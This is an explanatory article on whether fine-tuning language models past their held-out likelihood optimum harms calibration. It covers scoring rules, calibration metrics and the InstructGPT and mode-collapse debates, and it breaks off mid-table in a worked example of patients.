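# Does fine-tuning past the likelihood optimum damage a language model's calibration and honesty?

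## What does it mean to fine-tune past the likelihood optimum?

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues documents competently but does not reliably answer questions. To turn it into an instruct model, which does what a user asks, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues the next-token training on example answers written by people or a stronger model.

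Fine-tuning past the likelihood optimum, or overtraining, means continuing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) after the model starts getting worse at predicting example answers it did not train on. Developers do this knowingly, because people and automatic judges often prefer the resulting answers. But predicting unseen answers well requires accurate probabilities, so a model that is getting worse at it may write better answers while misjudging its own uncertainty.

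### Log loss and its two curves

The standard measure of prediction is log loss, also called cross-entropy. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −log p. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Certainty in the right token costs nothing, and the penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero. For a prompt x and an example answer y of T tokens, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, define the quantity that SFT minimises as the sum of these losses over the whole answer. Divided by T, it becomes the average per token:

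$$-\frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p(y_1 \mid x) + \log p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \cdots + \log p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})\Big]$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to one token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the loss is lowest where the likelihood is highest, hence the term "likelihood optimum".

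Developers track this loss on both the training data and a held-out (or validation) set that the model never learns from. For roughly the first epoch, or full pass through the training data, both losses normally fall. The training loss then keeps falling because the model can always lower it further by memorising the training answers. Memorising their wording doesn't help with answers the model hasn't seen, so the held-out loss flattens, reaches a minimum and starts to climb. Nathan Lambert, in slides for a course on training with human feedback, describes overfitting as memorising examples instead of learning patterns that generalise. The standard remedy is early stopping, which means saving a copy of the model (a checkpoint) at intervals and keeping the one with the lowest held-out loss.

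*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024), a paper on generating fine-tuning data automatically, reports an unusually complete held-out loss curve. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral base model on 4,000 synthetic question-and-answer pairs for 15 epochs and measured log loss on held-out pairs after each epoch.

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
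| Held-out log loss | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.43 | 1.78 | 2.19 | 2.24 |

The optimum is at epoch 2, where the loss is 1.18. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the right token a probability of about 31% (a geometric average). By epoch 11, this probability had fallen to 11%. The curve levels off near the end, probably because the training schedule had by then shrunk each update almost to zero.

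The developers nonetheless kept the epoch-11 checkpoint. They used GPT-4-Turbo to compare each checkpoint's answers on 100 held-out prompts against reference answers, and corrected for its bias toward longer answers. The epoch-2 model won 20.4% of the time and the epoch-11 model 52.8%. Some of that peak is luck, because 100 prompts is a small sample and the checkpoints on either side of epoch 11 scored 39.5% and 42.8%. But the gap between epoch 2 and every checkpoint after epoch 6 is too large to be luck.

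Kopiczko and colleagues measured how often the model's top prediction matched the next token in the answers it was trained on. For the Olmo 3 7B base model, the figure was 76% after one epoch, 98% after 16 and 100% after 32. (These were separate runs with a fixed number of updates, so more epochs also meant fewer distinct examples.) As the number of epochs increased, training loss approached zero and held-out loss rose substantially. Predictions on held-out text also had lower entropy, meaning that their probabilities were less spread out. More epochs therefore made the model more confident on text that it predicted less well, while its scores on mathematics and science benchmarks improved.

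### The InstructGPT checkpoint

The best-known case of deliberate overtraining is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on about 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers, most of them written by hired contractors. The held-out loss showed overfitting after the first epoch.

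Ouyang and colleagues kept training because more epochs raised both human ratings and the score from a reward model, a second network trained on people's rankings of answers to predict how much people would like a new one. They picked their final SFT models by reward-model score on held-out prompts because they had found that it predicted human preferences better than held-out loss did. Neither the score nor the ratings measure how accurate a model's probabilities are.

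In the same project, OpenAI trained the reward model for only one epoch, because further passes quickly worsened its held-out loss. That loss mattered because a reward model is useful only if its predictions hold up on new answers. OpenAI judged the SFT model by its writing instead.

OpenAI trained the final InstructGPT models from versions of GPT-3 that had only 2 epochs of SFT, with some pretraining text mixed in and settings that kept held-out losses low. It then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes answers and the training procedure shifts it towards those that the reward model scores highly. The heavily overtrained 16-epoch models served only as a baseline. The InstructGPT paper is good evidence that overtraining pleased raters, but any oddities in the finished InstructGPT models should not be attributed to those 16 epochs.

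Replacing likelihood with a reward model's score carries a risk, because the score is only a proxy for quality. According to Lambert, optimising hard against a proxy usually improves true quality at first and then makes it worse. But picking one checkpoint out of a handful applies far less optimisation pressure than running reinforcement learning against the score, and in OpenAI's case the human ratings agreed with the proxy.

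### Epoch counts since then

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) also trained for many epochs after InstructGPT. In *LIMA*, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model for 15 epochs on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. They found that perplexity (the exponential of log loss) did not track answer quality, so they used 50 held-out prompts to choose checkpoints by hand between the 5th and 10th epochs.

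Kopiczko and colleagues collected epoch counts from more recent recipes, several of them for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The Olmo 3 team ran two epochs over more than 2 million examples. DeepSeek-R1's developers ran two or three on a large curated set, and Meta reported only "multiple epochs" for Llama 3. Counts are higher where the data is scarce and hand-picked. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a long-reasoning model for 5 epochs, and the recipe for LIMO, a small curated reasoning set, used 15. Most of these teams reported the number without testing alternatives.

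An epoch count alone is weak evidence of overtraining, because the optimum depends on the dataset's size and variety and on the learning rate. Two passes over 2 million varied examples could easily end before held-out loss reaches its minimum, while InstructGPT's models had passed their minimum held-out loss after one pass over 13,000. We need a model's held-out loss to know whether it is overtrained, and the recipe summaries for Olmo 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 don't include it.

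Kopiczko and colleagues recommend the practice. In their experiments, training for 128 epochs on 400 examples beat training for one epoch on 51,200 examples by 12 to 26 percentage points on reasoning benchmarks, with the same number of updates. They propose adding epochs until the model predicts its training tokens almost perfectly, which is nearly the opposite of early stopping.

### An argument about a model that was too sure

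The suspicion that this kind of training distorts a model's probabilities arose in late 2022, in a debate about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Users had noticed that the model put nearly all its probability on a single answer when many would do. For example, it often gave 97 when asked for a random number. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, posted on 8 November 2022, originally blamed RLHF in its title, but was later corrected because several sources had said that OpenAI did not use RLHF on this model. According to OpenAI's own description, given in a comment quoted in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, the company had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers rated 7 out of 7, and had kept RLHF for the successor, text-davinci-003.

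In the LessWrong post "Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good", Charlie Steiner (2022) recommended replacing RLHF with a method that attaches human ratings to texts, trains the model to predict text given its rating, and then asks it for highly rated text. Steiner expected this to preserve the variety that RLHF removes. A commenter objected that text-davinci-002 was the closest existing model to this, since it had learned to imitate highly rated samples, and that its output had still lost variety.

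Steiner wondered whether fine-tuning a model on its own rated outputs might amount to a step of reinforcement learning. The commenter saw no particular reason to think so, and leaned towards explaining it as "some general symptom of over-finetuning language models" or a technical detail such as weight decay. Steiner then recalled reading that the model had overfitted after one epoch and that OpenAI had kept training because the test score kept improving.

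That recollection closely matches the passage about SFT in the InstructGPT paper, but the passage describes that paper's own models. OpenAI had not disclosed whether it trained text-davinci-002 the same way, and Steiner called the released details "super sparse". The participants in the exchange arrived at a reasonable hypothesis but did not test it.

Steiner and the commenter also disagreed about whether the training objective affects how to read the model's outputs. Steiner thought it made more sense to read them as probabilities when the objective was a proper scoring rule, a score that is best on average for a forecaster who reports true probabilities. The commenter replied that the network outputs a probability distribution either way. Overtraining is an awkward case for both positions, because SFT still uses log loss, a proper scoring rule, in the sixteenth epoch, but by then the model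 is being scored on answers it has already seen fifteen times.

The dispute over what causes mode collapse continued into 2023. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* pointed out that text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, generally did not have the problem, and concluded that some other part of its predecessor's training was probably responsible. A commenter disagreed, citing reinforcement learning's long history of such collapses and OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's calibration changed markedly after RLHF. Comparing released models cannot settle this, because two OpenAI models differ in data, method and length of training. Isolating the effect of extra epochs takes a series of checkpoints from the same fine-tuning run, or runs that differ only in the number of epochs.

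### Better samples, truthful probabilities, honest answers

Whether overtraining does damage depends on whether we measure the quality of the model's answers, the calibration of its probabilities, or the honesty of what it writes.

A model's probabilities are truthful when they are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are correct. Honesty here means asserting only what the model has good grounds for and reporting its uncertainty accurately. Calibration is fairly easy to check with enough questions whose answers are known. Honesty is harder to check because it depends on whether what a model writes matches what it in some sense believes, and nobody can observe those beliefs directly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore measured whether statements were true instead.

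Answers that people rate highly are not always honest. OpenAI told the labellers producing InstructGPT's training data to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness, and reversed that priority only for the final evaluations. A reward model trained on such labels can give a high score to an answer that sounds confident and useful but has little support.

Calibration and honesty can also diverge, as an example from the debate over text-davinci-002 shows. Suppose a user asks a model whether a claim is true, and the model's evidence supports an 80% chance that it is. One model answers "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time. Its token probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but it never expresses doubt, and one in five users gets the less likely answer. Another model always answers "Probably". Its token probabilities have collapsed onto one word and no longer reflect the 80%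 estimate, but its reply is more honest. A developer may want this low entropy. However, a model that always answered "Yes" would have equally low entropy, and the user couldn't tell that the answer had a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

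## How can one tell whether a model's probabilities are truthful?

A single answer can't show whether the probability behind it was truthful. If a model gives a claim an 80% chance and the claim turns out to be false, the 80% may still have been right. Checking a model's probabilities requires many forecasts with known outcomes and a scoring method under which a forecaster can't expect to score better by exaggerating. Several of the standard tools come from meteorologists, who faced this problem long before language models existed.

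### Proper scoring rules

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that the scoring systems of the day could reward weather forecasters for predicting something other than what they expected. He proposed asking for probabilities and penalising the squared distance between the forecast and what happened. For a yes-or-no event, the modern Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (Brier's original score is twice this, because he added the squared errors for "yes" and "no".) Two years later the statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score, which is the log loss that developers now use to train language models.

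Both are proper scoring rules. Write S(p, q) for the expected penalty when a forecaster reports the probabilities p and the outcomes actually follow the probabilities q. For a language model, q is how often each token or answer really occurs in cases of that kind. By the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005) give in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a score is proper if no report beats the truth on average:

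$$S(q, q) \le S(p, q) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q$$

It is strictly proper if every untruthful report does worse, so that the two sides are equal only when p = q. (Gneiting and Raftery count rewards instead of penalties, which flips the inequality.)

For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. The event happens with probability q and costs (1 − p)², or fails to happen with probability 1 − q and costs p², so the expected penalty is

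$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster has no influence over the last term, and the squared term is zero only at p = q. For log loss with any number of outcomes, the expected penalty also splits in two:

$$-\sum_i q_i \log p_i = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i + \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the true probabilities, which again doesn't depend on the report. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra loss from reporting p when the truth is q. To see that it can't be negative, use the fact that log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1:

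$$\sum_i q_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i} \le \sum_i q_i\left(\frac{p_i}{q_i} - 1\right) = \sum_i p_i - \sum_i q_i = 0$$

The left side is the KL divergence with its sign reversed. The divergence is therefore zero when p = q and positive otherwise.

There are infinitely many other proper scores. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of a result by John McCarthy (1956) and Leonard Savage (1971) that describes all of them. If the true probability is q, a perfectly truthful forecaster's expected penalty is q(1 − q) under the Brier score and the entropy under log loss. Plotted against q, both are arches that touch zero at 0 and 1 and peak at one half. The expected penalty of a forecaster who always reports p is a straight line, tangent to the arch at q = p. An arch lies below its tangents, so reporting anything but the true probability has a higher expected penalty. Any curve that bends downwards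 everywhere yields a strictly proper score in the same way.

### A worked example: 70/30

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and in cases like this one A is right 70% of the time. A model does best by reporting 0.70 for A. The table gives the expected scores for this report and three others, using natural logarithms.

| Reported probability of A | Expected log loss | Expected Brier score | Top choice is right |
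|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.685 | 0.246 | 70% |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 70% |
| 0.97 | 1.073 | 0.283 | 70% |
| 0.999 | 2.073 | 0.299 | 70% |

A model that reports 0.97 does worse on both scores than one that reports a nearly uninformative 0.51. Brier's illustration uses the same odds. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell the days apart did best by giving rain a 30% chance every time. Brier wrote that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

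Accuracy is the same in all four rows. In Gneiting and Raftery's terms, accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because the truthful report gets the best possible score but so does every other report with the same most likely answer. Fine-tuning could therefore raise the probability a model gives its most likely answer from 0.70 to 0.97 on thousands of questions without changing its benchmark accuracy. For the same reason, we can't use a rise in mathematics accuracy after extra epochs to judge whether a model's probabilities are truthful.

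The average probability that a model gives to the right answer is an improper measure, though a tempting one. In the example, its expected value is 0.58 for the truthful report and 0.688 for the report of 0.97, and it keeps growing until the reported probability reaches 1.

Log loss and the Brier score treat extreme forecasts differently. If an event doesn't happen, having forecast it at 0.999 instead of 0.97 nearly doubles the log loss but barely changes the Brier score, which can't exceed 1 on a single forecast. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) reports that Savage showed the quadratic (Brier) score is the only one with a symmetric loss for two outcomes. Under this score, reporting 97% when the true probability is 70% adds as much expected loss as reporting 70% when the true probability is 97%. Under log loss, the first mistake adds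 0.462 and the second only 0.247, so log loss penalizes overconfidence more.

Log loss is also practical for language models because, with more than two outcomes, it is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Evaluators can therefore ignore how the model spread the remaining probability over tens of thousands of other tokens. The drawback is that a few confidently wrong predictions can account for most of a rise in the average.

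The proofs assume that outcomes are drawn from the true probabilities q. Answers a model has memorised are not drawn from q, so only scores on held-out data are evidence that its probabilities are truthful.

### Two reasons for log loss to rise

Even on held-out data, a rise in log loss doesn't by itself prove miscalibration. Sort a model's answers into groups by the confidence it gave them. Let group g hold a share w of all answers, let c be the model's confidence in that group, and let a be the fraction of the group that is right. Applying the identity from the log-loss proof to each group and averaging gives

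$$\text{log loss} = \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{KL}(a_g \,\|\, c_g)}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\sum_g w_g\,H(a_g)}_{\text{refinement loss}}$$

Here H(a) is the entropy of an event with probability a. For the Brier score, the two parts are the averages of (c − a)² and of a(1 − a). Calibration loss is zero if confidence matches accuracy in every group. Refinement loss is low if the model separates questions it nearly always gets right from those it nearly always gets wrong, and high if every group mixes the two. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces the general form of this split to DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves a version for any strictly proper score.

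Some authors divide refinement loss further. For the Brier score, *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) expresses it as the uncertainty of the overall success rate minus "resolution", the amount by which the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate.

Suppose three checkpoints each get 70% of their answers right. Checkpoint A is 90% confident on half of the questions and 50% confident on the other half, and its accuracy in each half matches its confidence. Checkpoint B is 70% confident on every question. Checkpoint C separates the questions as well as A does, but it is 99% confident on the half it gets right 90% of the time and 70% confident on the half it gets right 50% of the time.

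| Checkpoint | Log loss | Calibration loss (log) | Refinement loss (log) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calibrated, separates well | 0.509 | 0 | 0.509 | 0.170 |
| B: calibrated, doesn't separate | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.210 |
| C: overconfident, separates well | 0.625 | 0.116 | 0.509 | 0.194 |

A developer who saw log loss rise from 0.51 to just over 0.6 couldn't tell from that alone whether the model had become B or C. The two cases need different repairs. Rescaling C's confidence would recover everything it lost, but B no longer produces the information needed to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) warn in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that although all proper scores rate the truth best, they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. In the table, log loss ranks B ahead of C, while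 the Brier score reverses that order.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) separates refinement loss into information the forecaster had but failed to use, and uncertainty that no forecaster could remove given the same inputs. This helps a little when comparing checkpoints, because the held-out examples are the same at every epoch. The irreducible part is therefore constant, and a rise in loss must come from miscalibration or lost information.

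Another clue is entropy. If a model's whole distribution over next tokens is calibrated, its average log loss equals the average entropy of its predictions, an equality related to what researchers call entropy calibration. Checkpoint B passes this test, with 0.611 for both. Checkpoint C has a log loss of 0.625 and an average entropy of only 0.333. In the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, held-out loss rose while entropy fell, and a model that was calibrated at the outset can't go through both changes and stay calibrated. (One that started out underconfident could, for a while.)

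But their result is about tokens, and most tokens in an example answer reflect phrasing and layout. A model may become overconfident about whether the next word is "However" or "But" without becoming overconfident about which drugs interact. To find out whether its confidence in its answers is justified, we have to score the answers.

### Expected calibration error and its weaknesses

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It requires a confidence and a right-or-wrong verdict for each of N answers. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers n in each bin:

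$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Here is an invented example with 200 answers.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.070 |

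The ECE is 0.09, or nine percentage points. The same bins give a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Overconfident bins fall below it and underconfident bins above it. In the example, the first point would lie above the line and the last well below. Unlike ECE, the diagram shows the direction of each error. According to *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), long horizontal stretches in the diagram are also a sign of weak separation, since accuracy there stays the same while confidence changes.

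ECE is not a proper score. A model can get an ECE of zero by giving every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Checkpoint B does this. Its ECE of zero correctly shows that its average confidence matches its accuracy, but nobody could use that confidence to decide which answers to check. Reporting the Brier score alongside ECE guards against this problem.

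The result also depends on the bins. Putting all 200 answers in one bin lowers the ECE from 0.09 to 0.05, because underconfidence on some answers cancels overconfidence on others. Very narrow bins can inflate the ECE, because each holds few answers. With 10 answers in a bin, a perfectly calibrated model that is 70% confident will often get 6 or 8 right, and either result adds to the ECE. The average gap between confidence and accuracy from luck alone is about 0.11. Two papers that bin differently can therefore report different ECEs for the same model. The choice can matter more with confident models, whose answers mostly fall into the top bin if all bins have equal width. Some researchers instead choose bins that hold equal numbers of answers.

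Sampling error remains even then. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) measured the ECE of the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, using 11 equally filled bins. Before any further training, the ECE was 0.097, with a 95% interval from 0.075 to 0.126. In a test of that size, a difference of one percentage point in ECE between two checkpoints would be hard to distinguish from noise.

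Calibration also depends on the set of questions used to measure it. A model that is underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones can look calibrated on one mix of the two and miscalibrated on another.

Developers seldom publish ECE, although most benchmarks already provide the data needed to calculate it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3, and found no calibration figures. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did include calibration figures.

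### Ranking answers by confidence

ECE requires answers to be right or wrong, which doesn't suit translations or summaries that can be better or worse by degrees. For those, *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) uses the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). Start with all of a model's answers and discard them one at a time, the least confident first, recording the average quality of those that remain. If confidence tracks quality, the average climbs as the weak answers go. The area under this curve (AUC) is then compared with the area for discarding at random and the area for an oracle that always discards the worst remaining answer:

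$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{confidence}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 1 matches the oracle, and a PRR of 0 is no better than chance. A negative PRR means the model tends to be more confident in its worse answers.

PRR uses the order of the confidences, not their size. Checkpoints A and C from the earlier table both have a PRR of about 0.56, although A is perfectly calibrated and C gives 99% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time. Checkpoint B is also perfectly calibrated, but its PRR is 0. Doubling the odds a model gives to every answer wouldn't change its PRR. The same is true of AUROC, a common measure of how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

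*Confident in a Confidence Score* nonetheless uses the word "calibration" for what PRR measures. This matters when comparing studies of fine-tuning, because a drop in PRR means the model has become worse at distinguishing its good answers from its bad ones, while its stated percentages may have become more or less accurate. PRR is the right measure for choosing the least certain tenth of answers to send to a human reviewer, but it doesn't show whether a user should believe a figure of 90%.

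### Where a model's confidence comes from

All of these measures require a confidence value as input. A weather forecaster states one number, but there are at least four ways to measure a language model's confidence, and they can give different results.

**Answer-token probability.** On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as its next token. Sahoo rescales these four to sum to one and takes the largest as the model's confidence. The method takes little compute and no sampling, but the rescaling hides any probability the model gave to other tokens. If a model reasons in writing before it answers, the letter's probability also depends on that reasoning. It may be close to 1 merely because the reasoning ended with "so the answer is C", even if a second attempt would have ended with B.

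Longer answers are harder to assess because token probabilities multiply. A 20-token answer with a probability of 0.9 at every step has a total probability of 0.12. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric average, which gives 0.9 again, but that figure is not the probability of any event. The same answer can also be worded in several ways, which divides its probability among them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give the example of a model that might reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each string may have a modest probability even when the probabilities of all the replies naming Paris add up to nearly 1.

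Nakkiran and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling many replies to the same question without altering the model's probabilities. A second language model reduces each reply to a short answer, and replies with the same meaning go into one group. The semantic confidence is the share of replies in the largest group. If 7 of 10 replies mean "Paris", the semantic confidence is 70%.

This method takes many times more computation than a single reply, and it relies on the second model to group replies correctly. Small samples inflate the confidence estimate. When a model is evenly split between two answers, the larger group in a sample of ten will hold about 62% of the replies on average. The method also treats variety as doubt, even when a question has several good answers. A model that splits its replies between Lyon and Nice when asked to name a French city isn't unsure of anything. Conversely,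 a model that has learned a popular misconception can repeat it in every sample and get a confidence estimate of 100%.

**The probability that its own answer is true.** Another method is to show the model a question and the answer it proposed, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability of the token "True", which researchers call P(True). This works for answers of any length and reduces the many possible wordings to a single token. But the model is now judging an answer instead of producing one, and it may be good at only one of these tasks. A general bias towards "True" would make it look confident about everything. Framing can also matter. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer supplied by the user.

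**Verbal confidence.** Finally, one can ask the model how sure it is and take a reply such as "I am 80% sure" at face value. This needs no access to the model's internals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that in instruct models, verbal confidence is sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities but is sensitive to how the prompt is phrased. Because the number is itself generated text, a model can produce "90%" because that figure was common in its training answers, whatever its other probabilities are. A poor result could therefore mean either that the model has no usable estimate of its own uncertainty or that it has one and fails to put it into words.

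For someone using a chatbot, verbal confidence and the hedges around it are usually the only signals on the screen.

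## Why might training past the optimum spoil calibration?

Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of a large group of answers, but only 60% of them are right. Lowering its confidence to 60% would cut its average log loss on that group from 0.696 to 0.673. If no such adjustment would lower the model's loss on new questions, the model must be calibrated on them. Training past the likelihood optimum can spoil calibration on new questions because it keeps lowering the loss on answers the model has already seen while the loss on new ones rises.

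### Calibration and local loss optimality

The argument works at every confidence level and in both directions, as shown by Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* Take a predictor f that gives each case x a probability that some event will happen, such as an answer being right. A post-processing function κ replaces every forecast of 0.7 with some other number, every forecast of 0.8 with another, and so on, without looking at the cases again. For any strictly proper loss ℓ, the predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such function lowers its expected loss:

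$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x))] \le \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))] \quad \text{for every } \kappa$$

If f is calibrated, the event happens in a fraction v of the cases with forecast v. Under a proper loss, v is the best single forecast for that group, so κ can't lower the loss. If f is not calibrated, the event's frequency in some groups differs from the forecast, and replacing the forecast with the true frequency lowers the loss.

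This property is called local loss optimality. It is local because it compares a predictor only with adjusted versions of itself, so a predictor can have it and still be far from the best possible. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any number of outcomes and quantifies it. Calibration loss is exactly the loss that the best post-processing would remove, and refinement loss is what would remain.

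No real network is perfectly calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved an approximate version, which allows only post-processing that changes forecasts smoothly. If ε is the smooth calibration error, a measure related to ECE that needs no bins, the largest improvement such post-processing can make to the Brier score is between ε² and 2ε. For a model that gives 70% to every answer and is right 60% of the time, ε is 0.1 and the possible improvement is 0.01, the lower bound. Ten percentage points of overconfidence can therefore add as little as 0.01 to the Brier score, so a held-out loss curve can look almost flat while calibration gets worse.

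### Does training find the adjustment?

The theorem describes a finished predictor and doesn't guarantee that minimising a proper loss will produce a calibrated one. Błasiok and colleagues give a counterexample with logistic regression, which uses a fixed S-shaped curve to turn a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. In their example, the true probability is 0 on the left, exactly one half across a wide middle region, and 1 on the right. The S-curve can't match these steps, so even the best fit is miscalibrated. Post-processing would help, but logistic regression can't represent the result.

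Deep networks are more flexible because a few extra layers can compute a smooth post-processing function. Błasiok and colleagues prove that an idealised training procedure, which minimises loss plus a mild complexity penalty, yields good calibration if post-processing any network in the family gives another network in the family. They only conjecture that ordinary gradient training also finds the easy improvements available from post-processing.

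*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes a similar argument about language models. If we multiply the probability of every response whose probability is above a certain threshold by a factor s, and rescale so that the total is still 1, the slope of the log loss at s = 1 is the total probability the model gives those responses minus how often they actually occur. If the slope isn't zero, a slight change in s would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that change hasn't reached a local minimum. The slope measures calibration at only one threshold, and a zero slope is weaker evidence of calibration than a low ECE.

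For whole answers, the adjustment has to apply equally to all replies with the same meaning. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to replies that mean "Paris", and answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of each "Paris" reply by 9/14, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, lowers the group's total to 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in meanings (its semantic confidence) is perfectly calibrated if and only if no reweighting of this kind, with a factor chosen for each confidence level, would lower the log loss. The theorem holds for any way of grouping replies.

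But a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as its eventual answer, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, which requires estimating which answer the reply will reach. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model can compute this estimate throughout its reply, a small additional circuit can produce the adjusted token probabilities. It is still an assumption that training learns such adjustments whenever they are easy.

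They tested the resulting prediction on five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and style of reply, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers to a grade-school mathematics question from the question alone. Calibration was better where the add-on predicted well. This supports the conjecture, but in most of the bad cases the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so some other effect of reasoning could also explain the pattern.

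### What changes when the training answers repeat

The theorems concern expected loss on new cases, while training lowers the loss on the training examples. The difference hardly matters during the first epoch, because the model's error on each example is computed before the model has learned from that example, which makes it as informative as an error on held-out text. Błasiok and colleagues make a similar point about pretraining on massive datasets, where lowering the training loss is effectively the same as lowering the test loss. From the second epoch on, training corrects the model's errors on answers it has already learned from.

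In SFT, each prompt usually comes with one reference answer, even if many would be acceptable. The training loss is therefore lowest when the model gives every token of that answer a probability of 1.

To see how a model can nonetheless learn a probability of 0.7, consider its logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. The gradient of the log loss with respect to the logit of option k is

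$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where p is the predicted probability and y is the label, which is 1 for the option in the training example and 0 for the others. Each training step moves the logits against this gradient, so it raises the labelled option and lowers the rest.

Now take ten prompts, seven labelled A and three labelled B, that differ in nothing relevant to the answer. If the model can't tell them apart, it gives all ten the same probability p of A, and the gradients add up to

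$$7(p - 1) + 3p = 10p - 7$$

The model learns the truthful probability, p = 0.7, because the gradients from the conflicting labels cancel there. But if it can tell the prompts apart by some irrelevant detail, it can fit each one separately. The gradient is then p − 1 on every A prompt and p on every B prompt, and each reaches zero only when the model is completely certain of the label.

### A worked example: ten patients

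Suppose the prompts describe ten patients with the same symptoms and differ only in the patient's name. Seven of the patients had illness A and three had illness B. In a minimal model, the logit for A is the sum of two weights, one for the symptoms and one for the patient's name. All weights start at zero. If a new patient has a name the model hasn't seen, the weight for that name is still zero, so the logit equals the symptom weight.

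The table shows this model as it trains by gradient descent with small steps. The top row is a model without name weights, so it can't memorise. Accuracy on new patients is 70% in every row.

| Stage | Training log loss | Confidence in A for new patients | Held-out log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't memorise, fully trained | 0.611 | 70% | 0.611 |
| Can memorise, at its likelihood optimum | about 0.3 | 70% | 0.611 |
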